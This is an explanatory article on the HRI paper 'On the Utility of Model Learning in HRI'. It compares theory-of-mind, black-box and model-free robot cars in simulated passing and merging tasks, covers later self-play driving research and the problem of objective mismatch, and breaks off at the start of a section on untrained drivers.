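# "On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI": when a robot should use an explicit model of the person

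## The question, the driving tasks and the two versions of the paper

Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the study of robots that work around people. Such a robot has to anticipate what the people near it will do and how its own actions will change what they do. For example, when a car starts to merge, the driver behind it usually brakes. A robot car that ignores this may wait for a gap that never opens, while one that relies on it too much may cause a crash. The robot's designers can build in assumptions about how people make decisions or let the robot learn from data alone.

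*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues, 2019) compares three kinds of robot in a simulated driving task. The robots differ in how much they assume about the person in the other car.

A *model-free learner* makes no assumptions about the person. It learns by trial and error which action to take, without predicting what the person will do or planning ahead. A *black-box learner* trains a neural network on records of what people did, then plans its own driving around the network's predictions. The network has no built-in notion that people want anything. A *theory-of-mind learner* assumes that the person is pursuing a goal, infers the goal from their behaviour, and predicts that they will keep pursuing it. The name comes from psychology, where a theory of mind is a set of assumptions about how someone else makes decisions. Choudhury and colleagues cite evidence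 that people treat one another as roughly rational in this way, but they don't think this settles what a robot ought to do.

A robot's *human model* is whatever it uses to predict how a person will act, including how they will respond to the robot. The black-box and theory-of-mind learners both have one, and choosing between them involves a familiar statistical trade-off. An assumption about the person's goals limits what the robot can learn. This helps when there is little data, because it keeps the robot from mistaking noise for patterns, but when there is a lot of data, a wrong assumption can keep the robot from learning patterns it would otherwise find. The paper therefore examines how large the advantage of a theory of mind is when its assumptions are exactly right, and how that advantage shrinks as the assumptions get worse.

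### Some terms

A *reward function* is a rule that scores outcomes, and an agent tries to maximise the score. A driver's score might rise with progress along the road and fall with closeness to other cars. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward function from observed behaviour. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out its key assumption, that the behaviour is optimal, or close to it, for that reward function.

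They also defined what researchers now call an *assistance game*, in which a person and a robot share one reward function that only the person knows at the start. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the robot only watches the person. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that the robot in an assistance game, by contrast, is a player whose actions can affect the outcome for the person. Each car in the driving tasks has its own reward, so these tasks are not assistance games, but they raise the same problem of learning about someone while taking actions that affect them.

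*Sample complexity* is how much data a method needs to reach a given performance. The kind of data also matters. A robot's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. *On-policy* data come from interactions in which the robot followed that policy, and *off-policy* data come from interactions in which something else chose the actions. For a robot car, recordings of people driving near other people are off-policy data. They are much easier to get than on-policy data, which require the robot to drive among people while it still drives badly.

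*Misspecification* means the person's true behaviour lies outside what the human model can represent. More data can improve the model's fit but can't make it correct.

### Where the model of the driver came from

The theory of mind in the experiments goes back to *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016). Autonomous cars had traditionally predicted where other cars would go and then planned to stay out of their way, which made them drive defensively. Dragan, a co-author of both the 2016 and the 2019 work, mentions cars that never get to merge on a highway or that sit stuck at four-way stops in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017).

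Sadigh and colleagues instead modelled the human driver as a planner with a reward function, obtained by inverse reinforcement learning, and had the car account for the driver's reaction when it planned. The car merged in front of people to slow them down. It blocked two lanes to move someone into a third, and at an intersection it backed up slightly to get the other driver to go first. These manoeuvres resulted from the optimisation, and nobody had coded them as signals. Dragan reports a user study in a driving simulator, in which the car earned significantly more reward when it planned for people's reactions than when it treated people as obstacles.

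One might expect the model to treat the two drivers as players in a full game, each reasoning about the other. Dragan gives several reasons against this. Such a game is too expensive to compute. When the two players want different things it also has many equilibria (outcomes in which neither gains by changing plans alone), and the robot can't tell which one the person has in mind. And people don't make everyday decisions this way in any case. The 2016 model cuts the reasoning short by having the person take the robot's plan as fixed and choose the best response to it:

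$$\mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R)=\arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_H} R_H(x^0,\mathbf{u}_R,\mathbf{u}_H)$$

Here $\mathbf{u}_R$ is the robot's planned sequence of actions, $\mathbf{u}_H$ is the person's, $x^0$ is the starting situation, and $R_H$ is the person's total reward over the steps the plan covers. The robot computes this response for the plans it considers and picks the plan that is best for itself.

Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the arrangement as a leader-follower game in which the car leads. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), whose authors include Sadigh and Dragan, objects that this model makes the human a pure follower. This is a weakness because the model cannot represent a driver who deliberately closes a gap to make the robot give up on merging.

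### Why simulated people

Choudhury and colleagues give three reasons why comparing all three learners on the road, though ideal, would not settle much. Research on how people make decisions is ongoing, so any answer would hold only for today's theories of mind, not better ones that may follow. The trials would be very expensive, and robots would have to fail around real people, which is hard to accept in a safety-critical task. The answer may also depend on how much data a robot can get, which nobody knows in advance.

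With a simulated person, the experimenters know how the person decides, so they can make the robot's assumptions exactly right, or wrong in a chosen way. They can also vary the amount of data while keeping everything else the same.

The idea came from control theory. Tu and Recht (2017), in *Least-Squares Temporal Difference Learning for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, compared learning methods on a standard problem with a known exact solution. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the control input, plus noise, and the cost is quadratic in state and input. A model-based method estimates the linear function from data and computes a controller from the estimate. The model-free method that they tested estimates the long-run cost of different actions without estimating that function. On one small example with three state variables, the model-free method needed 3,000 time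 steps to reach about the same error that the simplest model-based method reached after 250.

Their theory supported the same conclusion but did not prove a gap, because it only compared two upper bounds. Tu and Recht (2018) proved one in a follow-up, *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*. For evaluating a fixed controller, they found a family of problems on which the standard model-free estimator needs more data than the model-based one by a factor that grows with the number of state variables.

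Choudhury and colleagues argue that a method that struggles on a simple system has little chance in the real world. This seems right, but a method that does well on the simple system may still fail on the road. The analogy is also limited because Tu and Recht's model-based learner correctly assumed that the system was linear. The equivalent in HRI is a robot whose theory of mind is exactly right, so the driving experiments also needed drivers who don't behave as the theory assumes.

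### The simulated driver

The driver's car has a position, a speed and a heading, and the driver controls acceleration and rate of turn. At every step the driver looks five steps ahead and picks the actions with the lowest total cost. (A cost is a reward with its sign flipped.) Five things enter into it:

- nearness to the robot's car, a bell-shaped penalty that peaks where the two cars would coincide
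- nearness to the edges of the lane, also bell-shaped, which keeps the driver toward the middle
- forward progress, which lowers the cost by the distance gained along the road
- hard control, with a cost of $\exp(a-a_{max})+\exp(\omega-\omega_{max})$ for acceleration $a$ and turning rate $\omega$, so that it climbs steeply once either goes past its bound
- leaving the road, another exponential penalty

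The driver adds these up with fixed weights. The researchers tuned the weights until the driving looked natural in a series of scenarios, so the "true" person in these experiments reflects their sense of plausible driving.

The driver also gets the robot's plan, as in the 2016 model. This avoids the regress in which the person thinks about the robot thinking about the person. Choudhury and colleagues call the assumption "very strong" and compare it to reading the robot's mind. Real drivers see a car drift toward the lane line or slow down, and have to guess what it will do next. The simulated driver can start to make room before the robot has moved, which probably makes the driver easier to influence than a real one would be. The learners' training data are more realistic in this respect, since they contain only the actions both cars carried out and no plans.

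In its basic form, the driver matches the theory-of-mind learner's assumptions exactly, both in its objective and in how it plans. Later experiments alter the driver so that it no longer matches those assumptions.

### Two tasks and two sets of authors

Rohan Choudhury, then at Caltech, and Gokul Swamy, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan of UC Berkeley posted the paper in January 2019, with Choudhury and Swamy as equal first authors. They presented it that year at the ACM/IEEE conference on human-robot interaction. In the conference version, the two cars start in the same lane, with the robot behind. The robot's reward resembles the human driver's but gives forward progress ten times as much weight, which makes the robot pushy.

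The robot does poorly if it stays in its lane and brakes, and it also loses reward if it swings wide to overtake. It does best when it presses forward and gets the person to make room, so that it can pass while moving only slightly from the middle of the lane. Although the researchers don't recommend driving this way, they chose the task because they thought a robot could do well at it only by accounting for its own influence on the person.

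They later changed their minds about how well it served that purpose. In May 2020 they posted a reworked version under the same title, with Jens Schulz as an additional author and Swamy's name now first. In this version, the robot starts ahead of the person on a three-lane road, and trucks block two of the lanes. The robot has to merge into the remaining lane, and it gets the highest reward if it merges in front of the person, who then has to slow down. It can instead let the person pass and then merge behind them, which is safe but takes longer. The revision also makes the test harder by drawing its starting positions from a more difficult subset of those used in training, whereas the conference version drew training and test positions from the same distribution.

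The authors made the change because most wrong predictions in the first task still led to the right plan. A robot that starts behind someone and wants to get ahead will press forward almost regardless of what it expects them to do, and the person then moves over. According to the revision, random predictions are just as useful as accurate ones in a setting like this. In the merging task, the plan depends on the prediction. The robot waits if it expects the person to hold their speed, because it predicts a collision if it merges in front, but it merges if it expects them to brake.

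"Just as useful" may be a little too harsh on the first task, which did show some difference between the learners. In the conference experiments, a black-box learner with only off-policy data never learned to pass. Still, a good score on that task is weak evidence of a good human model.

Caltech's repository still lists *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (2019) with the older conference abstract. According to that abstract, black-box approaches "eventually dominate" once there is enough interaction data. In the 2020 experiments, they caught up with approaches that use an explicit model of the person in most cases but never outperformed them.

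## How the three kinds of robot learn, and how they did with a correct model of the driver

The theory-of-mind and black-box learners both predict how the driver will respond to a candidate plan and search for the plan that earns the robot the most reward given that prediction. They differ in how they make the prediction.

### Theory of mind

The theory-of-mind learner assumes that the driver's reward at each step is a weighted sum of features:

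$$r_H=\sum_i \theta_i\,\phi_i(x_H,x_R,u_H,u_R)$$

Here $x_H$ and $x_R$ are the states of the driver's car and the robot's car, and $u_H$ and $u_R$ are their actions. Each feature $\phi_i$ is a number computed from these states and actions, such as how close the cars are or how far the driver has advanced. Its weight is $\theta_i$, and $\theta$ is the whole set of weights. When the theory of mind is exactly right, the features are the ones the simulated driver uses, and the robot only has to find the weights.

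The robot learns the weights from demonstrations. Choudhury and colleagues placed the simulated driver near another car that drove various trajectories, and recorded the driver's responses. The robot then uses inverse reinforcement learning to look for weights that make the recorded behaviour close to optimal. For example, if the driver slows down a lot to keep away from the other car, the weight on closeness must be large compared with the weight on progress.

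With the weights in hand, the robot can compute the driver's best response $\mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R;\theta)$ to any plan $\mathbf{u}_R$. It then chooses its own plan through that response:

$$\mathbf{u}_R^*(\theta)=\arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_R} R_R\big(x_R,x_H,\mathbf{u}_R,\mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R;\theta)\big)$$

where $R_R$ is the robot's total reward over the steps of the plan. The search starts from some plan and improves it in small steps, so it needs to know how a small change in the plan changes the reward. By the chain rule, this has two parts:

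$$\frac{dR_R}{d\mathbf{u}_R}=\frac{\partial R_R}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R}+\frac{\partial R_R}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H}\,\frac{d\mathbf{u}_H^*}{d\mathbf{u}_R}$$

The first part is the direct effect of the robot driving differently. The second is the effect through the driver's response, and its last factor measures how much that response changes when the robot's plan changes. The robot computes this factor by implicit differentiation. At the driver's best response, no small change in the driver's actions would raise the driver's reward. This must stay true as the robot's plan changes, which determines how the response must change. This kind of search can stop at a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall.

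The robot carries out only the first action of the plan, then observes what the driver did and plans again from the new situation.

### The black box and its data

The black-box learner replaces the best response with a neural network:

$$\mathbf{u}_H=f(h,x,\mathbf{u}_R)$$

Here $h$ holds the recent states and actions of both cars, and $x$ holds their current states. The network has three fully connected layers of 128 units each, and training reduces the gap between its output and what the driver did. The robot then plans as before, with $f$ in place of $\mathbf{u}_H^*$. The connections between the three layers alone have 32,768 weights, while the theory-of-mind learner has roughly one weight per feature. The network links the driver's actions to the robot's plan only if the data contain that link.

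The *off-policy* version trains once, on the same recordings that the theory-of-mind learner uses. These recordings show a driver near another car. Once the robot plans with the network, it drives differently from that car and creates situations that the recordings don't cover. This mismatch between the situations in training and those in use is called *covariate shift*.

Errors can then build on one another. As an invented example, suppose the network makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon = 0.01$ at each step in familiar situations, and that one mistake leads somewhere so unfamiliar that all later predictions are wrong too. Over $T$ steps, a mistake at the first step spoils $T$ predictions, a mistake at the second spoils $T-1$, and so on. The expected number of bad predictions is then at most

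$$\varepsilon\,\big(T+(T-1)+\dots+1\big)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

That gives 0.55 bad predictions over 10 steps and 2.1 over 20, so doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the error. Choudhury and colleagues therefore put the possible error at $O(\varepsilon T^2)$, so it can grow with the square of the horizon. This is a worst case, because a robot that reaches an unfamiliar situation may also return to a familiar one.

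The *on-policy* version deals with this by alternating between fitting the network and driving with it, so each round adds data on how the driver responded to the robot's current behaviour.

For the 2020 revision, Choudhury and colleagues added an *idealised* version, which mixes on-policy data with data from a robot that already plans with the true model of the driver. No real robot could collect such data, because it would need the model it is trying to learn, and the researchers acknowledge that the method in a sense "cheats". They include it because recordings of people driving near each other might serve the same purpose when the robot's best action is something people already do. Merging in front of someone who then makes room seems to be a good example.

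### Model-free learning

The model-free learner uses *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO). A neural network chooses an action based on the current situation, with some randomness so that the robot tries different actions. After the robot drives a batch of episodes, the algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward more likely. It limits each adjustment so that a single batch can't change the robot's behaviour too much, before collecting a new one. Choudhury and colleagues knew of methods that need less data, but chose PPO because researchers commonly used it as a baseline.

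PPO is hard to combine with the simulated driver because the driver responds to the robot's plan, and a PPO robot has no plan. In the conference version, the driver had access to the robot's policy instead and optimised against it. In the revision, the driver responded to a robot plan computed by assuming that the driver would hold a constant velocity.

### Results in the conference version

The researchers trained the theory-of-mind and black-box learners 30 times at each amount of data and tested every trained model from 25 starting positions. They trained PPO only once because it needed much more data.

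The theory-of-mind robot earned the most reward and needed the least data. It got the driver to move aside while it held an almost straight course. Its performance is to be expected, since it starts with the driver's exact way of reasoning and has only a few weights to learn.

The off-policy black-box robot never learned to pass. Its network did well on the usual test of a model, with a low error on recordings held back from training. But it modeled the driver well only in the kinds of situations that had been recorded, and the robot's own plans led to different ones.

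With on-policy data, the black-box robot learned to pass and earned almost as much reward as the theory-of-mind robot, but it needed about a hundred times as much data. It also passed less smoothly, and the driver moved aside less as it changed lanes. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that the network became accurate about the manoeuvres the robot had settled into but stayed inaccurate about similar but better ones. This problem was mild here and became much worse in the second task.

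### Results in the 2020 revision

In the merging task, the researchers first trained both kinds of human model on data from a driver alone on the road. This taught the models basics such as staying in lane and accelerating to the speed limit, but not how the driver reacts to another car. The off-policy data then came from a robot driving at constant velocity near the driver. The researchers trained each learner five times for each amount of data, and PPO four times.

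The theory-of-mind robot earned more reward than the black-box robot even before its model was trained on any interaction data. After the solo training, the two models made very similar predictions, so the difference came from the last factor in the chain rule above. That factor was close to zero for the black box because the driver's actions in the solo data didn't depend on the robot's plan. The black-box robot therefore planned as if it couldn't influence the driver, let the driver pass and merged behind. The theory-of-mind model includes a penalty for closeness, so it predicted that the driver would slow down for a merging car. Training on off-policy data then increased the theory-of-mind robot's reward further.

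The off-policy black box did not improve with more data. The robot affected the driver only mildly in the recordings used for training, and the network couldn't extrapolate to the stronger effect of a car merging directly ahead. More surprisingly, the on-policy black box did not improve either.

Only the idealised black box caught up with theory of mind, using about ten times as much data. Even this result is a little unclear, because in the text of the revision it matches theory of mind's performance, but in a figure caption it waits, on average, for the driver to pass before merging. The researchers got the same pattern when they removed the limits on how hard the cars could accelerate and turn.

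The factor of 100 and the factor of 10 come from different tasks and different kinds of data, so they don't show that black boxes became more efficient between versions. If anything, they understate the advantage of theory of mind, because they weight on-policy and off-policy samples equally, even though on-policy samples are much harder to collect.

### The on-policy trap

Why would a robot fail to learn from its own experience? Some invented numbers make this easier to see. Suppose that merging ahead earns the robot 10 if the driver yields and -20 if not, while waiting earns 4. If $p$ is the predicted chance that the driver yields, merging is worth it when

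$$10p-20(1-p)>4$$

which means $p>0.8$. Suppose also that the driver would in fact yield 95% of the time, so that merging earns 8.5 on average.

A predictor trained on solo driving has no examples of drivers yielding. Suppose it puts $p$ at 5%. The robot then expects merging to earn -18.5, so it waits. The driver goes by without slowing down, as the model predicted, and the robot adds this to its data. After a thousand rounds it has a thousand records of drivers who went by, all of which fit its predictions. It still earns 4.5 less per encounter than it would by merging, but nothing in its data shows this.

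To escape, the robot would have to merge at least a few times even though it predicts that each attempt will earn 22.5 less reward than waiting. A robot that only maximises predicted reward never tries. The idealised data work because they contain the merges that the robot would not attempt. The theory-of-mind robot avoids the trap in this example if its closeness penalty leads it to put $p$ at, say, 90%, which makes merging worth 7.

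The conference task probably had no such trap because the robot started behind the driver with a strong incentive to move forward. It drove ahead even without data, so it soon collected data on how the driver reacted. So whether on-policy learning works depends partly on whether the robot's initial mistakes happen to be informative.

Choudhury and colleagues attribute theory of mind's head start to the pre-training and the built-in collision feature. They expect that with a different initialisation, and off-policy data that showed no influence, it would have got stuck as the black boxes did, and on-policy data might not have fixed this.

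A driver alone on the road gives no information about how much drivers mind being close to other cars. Pre-training still ended with a nonzero weight on that feature, and that weight probably came more from its starting value than from the data. In effect, the designers had built in the assumption that people avoid collisions. This is a very safe assumption about drivers, but designers won't always have one this safe and useful. The researchers also think that better exploration could get the on-policy black box unstuck without idealised data, though it would require more data and lead to more poor outcomes during learning.

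### Was the comparison with PPO fair?

PPO did worst in both versions. It needed several orders of magnitude more data than the other learners and still earned less reward. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, covered the conference version in the Alignment Newsletter's *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality*. He objected to reading much into PPO's result because the other two learners had the exact physics of the simulation. Given both cars' actions, they could compute where the cars would be next, and only the driver's behaviour was unknown. PPO had to learn everything from scratch. In most research on deep reinforcement learning, model-based methods have to learn the physics too.

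Choudhury and colleagues knew about this handicap and tried to reduce it. They let the PPO robot practise alone on the road and didn't count that practice as data, but once the driver appeared it did about as badly as before. Phasing out the solo episodes gradually didn't help, and neither did a simpler driver who ignored the robot's plan. So ignorance of the physics may not be the whole explanation. In the revision, they suggest that merging is hard to discover by adding random noise to the controls because it demands precision. Still, one training run in the first version and four in the second, with default settings, are weak evidence about model-free learning in general. Shah's objection seems right methodologically, but it doesn't affect the comparison between theory of mind and the black box, since both had the same physics.

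Shah proposes a different analogy, in which the driver is the thing to learn, theory of mind corresponds to the model-based method, and the black box corresponds to the model-free one. In this analogy, the conference results fit the familiar trade-off between built-in assumptions and data. Shah expects AI systems to follow the same course, with more integrated systems replacing modular ones as data and computing power grow.

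### Model-free driving since 2025

Model-free driving has since improved greatly with the same algorithm, PPO. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it to train a driving policy at Apple without any human driving data. They trained it by *self-play*, in which every car in the simulator runs a copy of the policy, so the traffic improves as the policy does. Training covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The policy beat the best specialised systems on three standard benchmarks, although it has no separate module for planning or prediction.

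One of their tests resembles a larger version of the 2020 merging task. An obstruction forces several highway lanes into one, and every car has to get through. After 100 million training steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but only those on the right got past the obstruction. Merging appeared at around five billion steps and became reliable only at around 100 billion, or 90 million km of driving. PPO can evidently learn to merge, but it needed far too much experience to gather with real people on the road.

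Self-play gets around this by using simulated experience. Each simulated car is rewarded for things like reaching its goal, avoiding collisions and keeping to its lane, with randomly chosen weights that the other cars can't see. The theory-of-mind learner assumes something similar about the driver. The self-play policy doesn't explicitly infer anyone's reward, but it trains with cars that each pursue one, so the designers have arguably moved the theory of mind from the robot to the simulator.

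Copies of a robot may also settle on habits that people don't share. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained much smaller policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy them. In 63 test scenarios, a car on a main road met another coming from a side road marked with a give-way line. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the line changed who yielded in only one scenario. Two copies of the policy can manage this, but a human on the main road would expect to go first. Sisask and colleagues list overreliance on other drivers' cooperation among the policies' failures, and judge their collision rates too high for real roads.

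Adding a small amount of human data to self-play seems to reduce collisions a lot. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained a network to imitate a small set of human recordings, then ran self-play with a penalty for straying from that network's behavior. Among replayed human traffic, pure self-play caused a collision in 2.1% of scenarios. With 30 minutes of human driving data, the rate fell to 0.7%, compared with 1.6% for an imitation system trained on 52 days of such data. On a set of 200 especially difficult interactions, however, the rate was still between 2.1% and 2.8%.

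Other work has reduced the hardware the approach needs and extended it to cameras. In *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues released an open-source version that matches the Apple policy's benchmark performance and trains on one graphics processor instead of eight. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning directly from camera images needs too much data at the scale of full driving models. Instead, it uses a policy with access to the simulator's exact state to teach the camera-based policy, in situations the camera-based policy itself gets into. Self-play may not be essential. In *DriveZero* (2026), a policy trained as the only learner among replayed and rule-following cars did about as well on average as one trained among copies of itself.

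Most of these tests show little about how the robot influences the driver, which the merging task was designed to measure. A replayed human follows the recorded path whatever the robot does, so it can't brake to let the robot in. Cornelisse and colleagues also test with simulated cars that adjust their speed to the car ahead, but they don't establish how well the results from either kind of test apply to real roads.

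## What happened when the model of the driver was wrong

So far the simulated driver has made decisions exactly as the theory-of-mind learner assumes, but no real person will, whatever weights the robot learns. Choudhury and colleagues therefore altered the driver in several ways, each meant to reflect something a designer might get wrong about real drivers. They trained the theory-of-mind and black-box learners on data from each altered driver, and left out PPO because it had performed much worse than the other two.

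### The altered drivers

Three of the drivers plan differently from what the robot assumes:

- *Obstructed view.* The driver sees other cars only inside a double cone with an angle of 45°. The robot assumes all-round vision, so it may take risks in the belief that the driver has seen it.
- *Lane prediction.* The driver swerves out of the lane as soon as the robot's car angles slightly toward it. This driver reacts to the robot's heading and has no access to its plan.
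- *Myopic.* The driver looks one step ahead instead of five.

Another three differ in what they care about or can do:

- *Distance shape.* The original driver's discomfort depends only on how far apart the two cars are. For this driver, the zone of discomfort is longer than it is wide, so a car in the same lane is worse than one equally far to the side. (The two versions of the paper interpret this shape in opposite ways. The revision's reading, given here, seems to fit it better.)
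- *Tighter control limits.* The bounds on comfortable acceleration and turning are half as large.
- *Blind-spot protection.* The driver dislikes having a car in the blind spot, a feature that the robot's model lacks.

The *panicking* driver has the tighter control limits and also stops immediately if another car is less than two car lengths behind. The researchers meant this driver to resemble a nervous beginner. In the conference version, they considered it the furthest from the theory of mind.

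The 2020 revision added an *aggressive* driver, designed to create dangerous situations for a theory-of-mind robot. This driver wants to stay ahead of autonomous cars because it fears they will stop for no reason. The penalty for being close to the robot's car becomes a reward, and its peak moves to a spot in front of that car.

Some of these errors are easier to absorb than others. Halving the acceleration bound, for example, changes the cost of hard acceleration to

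$$\exp\!\left(a-\tfrac{a_{max}}{2}\right)=e^{a_{max}/2}\,\exp(a-a_{max})$$

The new cost is the old one multiplied by a constant, so the robot can come close to the altered driver by learning a larger weight. The match is exact if acceleration and turning have separate weights or equal bounds. But changing the weights in a model of a driver who plans five steps ahead generally won't reproduce the behavior of a driver who plans only one step ahead.

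Choudhury and colleagues warn that their alterations may not resemble the ways real people depart from a theory of mind. They also tested only one theory of mind, in one task at a time.

### The tipping point in the conference version

In the passing task, theory of mind kept its advantage when its errors were mild. With the obstructed-view, lane-prediction and blind-spot drivers, both learners earned almost as much reward as with the original driver, and theory of mind earned more with less data. Choudhury and colleagues' explanation suggests that the errors hardly mattered in this task, although they count the result as robustness. A robot that passes from behind is almost never in the driver's blind spot, and the lane-prediction rule had no effect because both cars started in the same lane.

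Both robots earned less reward with the tighter control limits, because the driver couldn't get out of the way quickly. The theory of mind robot still earned more than the other, which fits the algebra above.

The distance-shape driver differed enough from the theory-of-mind model that the black-box robot began to outperform the theory-of-mind robot after about 900 samples. With the myopic driver, this took about 500. With no data, both robots drove forward and crashed into the myopic driver. After 250 samples, the theory-of-mind robot had learned to change lanes and get past, while the black-box robot still crashed. The theory-of-mind robot then stopped improving. By 2,500 samples, the black-box robot had learned that it didn't need a full lane change, because it could push the driver out of the lane they shared. The theory-of-mind model could not represent the driver behaviour that made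 this possible.

The gap between the black-box and theory-of-mind robots was widest with the panicking driver, who stopped and became an obstacle. After 2,500 samples, the black-box robot changed lanes and passed at full speed. The theory-of-mind robot steered around the stationary car but didn't avoid it completely.

These black-box robots learned from on-policy data, which they collected by driving with the policy they had learned so far. On a real road, the one facing the myopic driver would still be crashing after 250 samples.

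The researchers explain the tipping point by the trade-off between assumptions and data, which statisticians call bias against variance. Wrong assumptions cause *bias*, which more data can't remove, while *variance* comes from the accidents of a particular data set and shrinks as the data grow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prediction errors after $n$ samples are

$$E_{ToM}=B+\frac{10}{n},\qquad E_{BB}=\frac{1000}{n}$$

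where $B$ is the theory of mind's contribution from bias, and the black box has none. The factor of 100 between the variance terms mirrors the difference in data needs with the original driver. The two errors are equal at

$$n=\frac{990}{B}$$

The black box overtakes theory of mind after 900 samples if $B$ is 1.1, and after 500 if $B$ is 1.98. If $B$ is only 0.1, it needs 9,900 samples, so theory of mind would stay ahead throughout an experiment that stops at 2,500.

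This explanation takes for granted that the robot with better predictions also drives better, which turned out to be false in the 2020 experiments.

### Why the black box did not overtake in 2020

In the merging task, theory of mind again did better at first with every altered driver. The black box caught up in most cases and didn't improve in a few, but it never did better than theory of mind. A lack of suitable data doesn't seem to explain this. Where possible, Choudhury and colleagues gave the black box idealised data from a robot that planned with the true model of the altered driver. Data from a robot that planned with the original driver's model worked about as well.

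Some changes to the driver made the task easier. The myopic driver, the panicking driver, and the driver with tighter control limits all drove more slowly, which left the robot more room to merge. In 2019, theory of mind had failed worst with the panicking driver, because the stopped car blocked a robot coming from behind. In 2020, the robot started in front, and the same kind of driver caused it little trouble.

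The aggressive driver is a more surprising case. The theory-of-mind robot expected this driver to slow down more than they did. It merged in front on the strength of that mistake and earned more reward than the black-box robot. Some invented numbers show how this can happen:

| | Merge in front | Wait |
|---|---:|---:|
| Theory of mind's prediction, within the planning horizon | 6 | 4 |
| True reward, within the planning horizon | 3 | 4 |
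| True reward, over the whole drive | 12 | 7 |

The *planning horizon* is how many steps ahead the robot looks when it chooses a plan. Within that horizon, the theory-of-mind robot predicts a benefit of 6 from merging and 4 from waiting, so it merges and ends up with 12. A robot with perfect predictions expects 3 from merging and 4 from waiting, so it waits and ends up with 7. Waiting is better within the planning horizon, but most of the benefit of merging comes later, when the robot has a clear road ahead.

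The wrong prediction helps only because it offsets an error in the planner. The planner's horizon is too short, so it undervalues merging, while the model wrongly predicts that the driver will yield, which makes merging look better than it is. With a longer horizon, the robot with perfect predictions would compare 12 with 7 and merge too.

The theory-of-mind robot was therefore lucky in this task. If merging were worth only 2 over the whole drive, perhaps because it sometimes ended in a collision, that robot would still merge and would score 5 less than the accurate one. Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that theory of mind might combine particularly badly with a short horizon in other environments. They still expect black-box methods to do better on average, given enough data from the right distribution.

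"On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI" also notes that merging was the right decision only under the reward function it specified. A robot that cuts in because it wrongly expects an aggressive driver to yield would worry most safety engineers, regardless of its score.

### Accurate predictions and good plans

Reinforcement learning researchers call the underlying problem *objective mismatch*. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) explains that training optimizes the model for low prediction error regardless of the task, while the policy has to earn reward in a particular task.

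Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal*, proved that the model that best fits the data need not give the best decisions. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected total reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, with future rewards discounted, and let $\hat Q^*(s,a)$ be the same quantity computed with the model. The model leads to optimal decisions if

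$$\arg\max_a \hat Q^*(s,a)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s$$

The model can be wrong about how good each action is, as long as it ranks the best one first. In one example, the owner of a battery pays twice as much to buy energy as they get for selling it, and local supply and demand fluctuate. A model that correctly predicts the average next charge leads to a policy far from optimal, because the model ignores the fluctuations, which matter when the battery is nearly empty.

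Two models with almost the same total prediction error can lead to very different results. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) used a small grid world in which an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Of the twelve numbers that describe each situation, six matter for the task and six describe distractions, such as an object that moves at random. Two models had total prediction errors of 0.151 and 0.152. The agent reached the goal 97% of the time with the model whose added errors were all in the distractions, but 37% of the time with the other, whose errors affected things like the agent's position.

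Across 55 models, total error had a rank correlation of only -0.25 with success, compared with -0.84 for error on the six relevant numbers. The experiment partly guarantees this result, because its planner ignores the distractions. Wang and colleagues also knew which numbers mattered. A designer of robot cars would have to estimate this, and when they tried to do so from a learned model, the method didn't work well.

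The evidence for driving is mixed. In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) replaced planners' learned predictions with the true future movements of other road users. This changed most scores very little in ordinary simulated traffic. On a benchmark of rare and highly interactive situations, it lowered every planner's score, in one case from 37 out of 100 to 25. Predictions still helped, since removing them altogether also lowered the scores, but the range of available plans seemed to matter more. Giving a rule-based planner more varied manoeuvres to choose from raised its score on the interactive benchmark from 42 to 64.

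The benefit of better prediction also depends on the planner. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) combined several predictors with two planners in 50 interactive traffic scenes and scored the driving from 0 to 1. With the planner that accounted for only the most likely future, extrapolating everyone's current motion scored 0.697, as much as the best neural predictor. With the planner that accounted for several possible futures, extrapolation scored 0.748, neural predictors scored between 0.790 and 0.850, and perfect predictions scored 0.881.

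The neural predictor that produced the best driving was not the most accurate one. It was a reduced version of a larger model, with 86% fewer parameters. The other road users in these scenes followed recorded paths, so the robot couldn't influence them.

In *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022), a planner did better with a learned predictor than with simple extrapolation, and about as well as when it was given the true future. Accurate prediction often matters, but ranking human models by prediction error may give a different order than ranking them by how well the robots drive, so anyone choosing between models has to compare the driving.

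### Drivers the robot had not trained with

A robot will also meet people unlike those in its training data, so Choudhury and colleagues took models trained on the original driver and tested them on the altered drivers without retraining.

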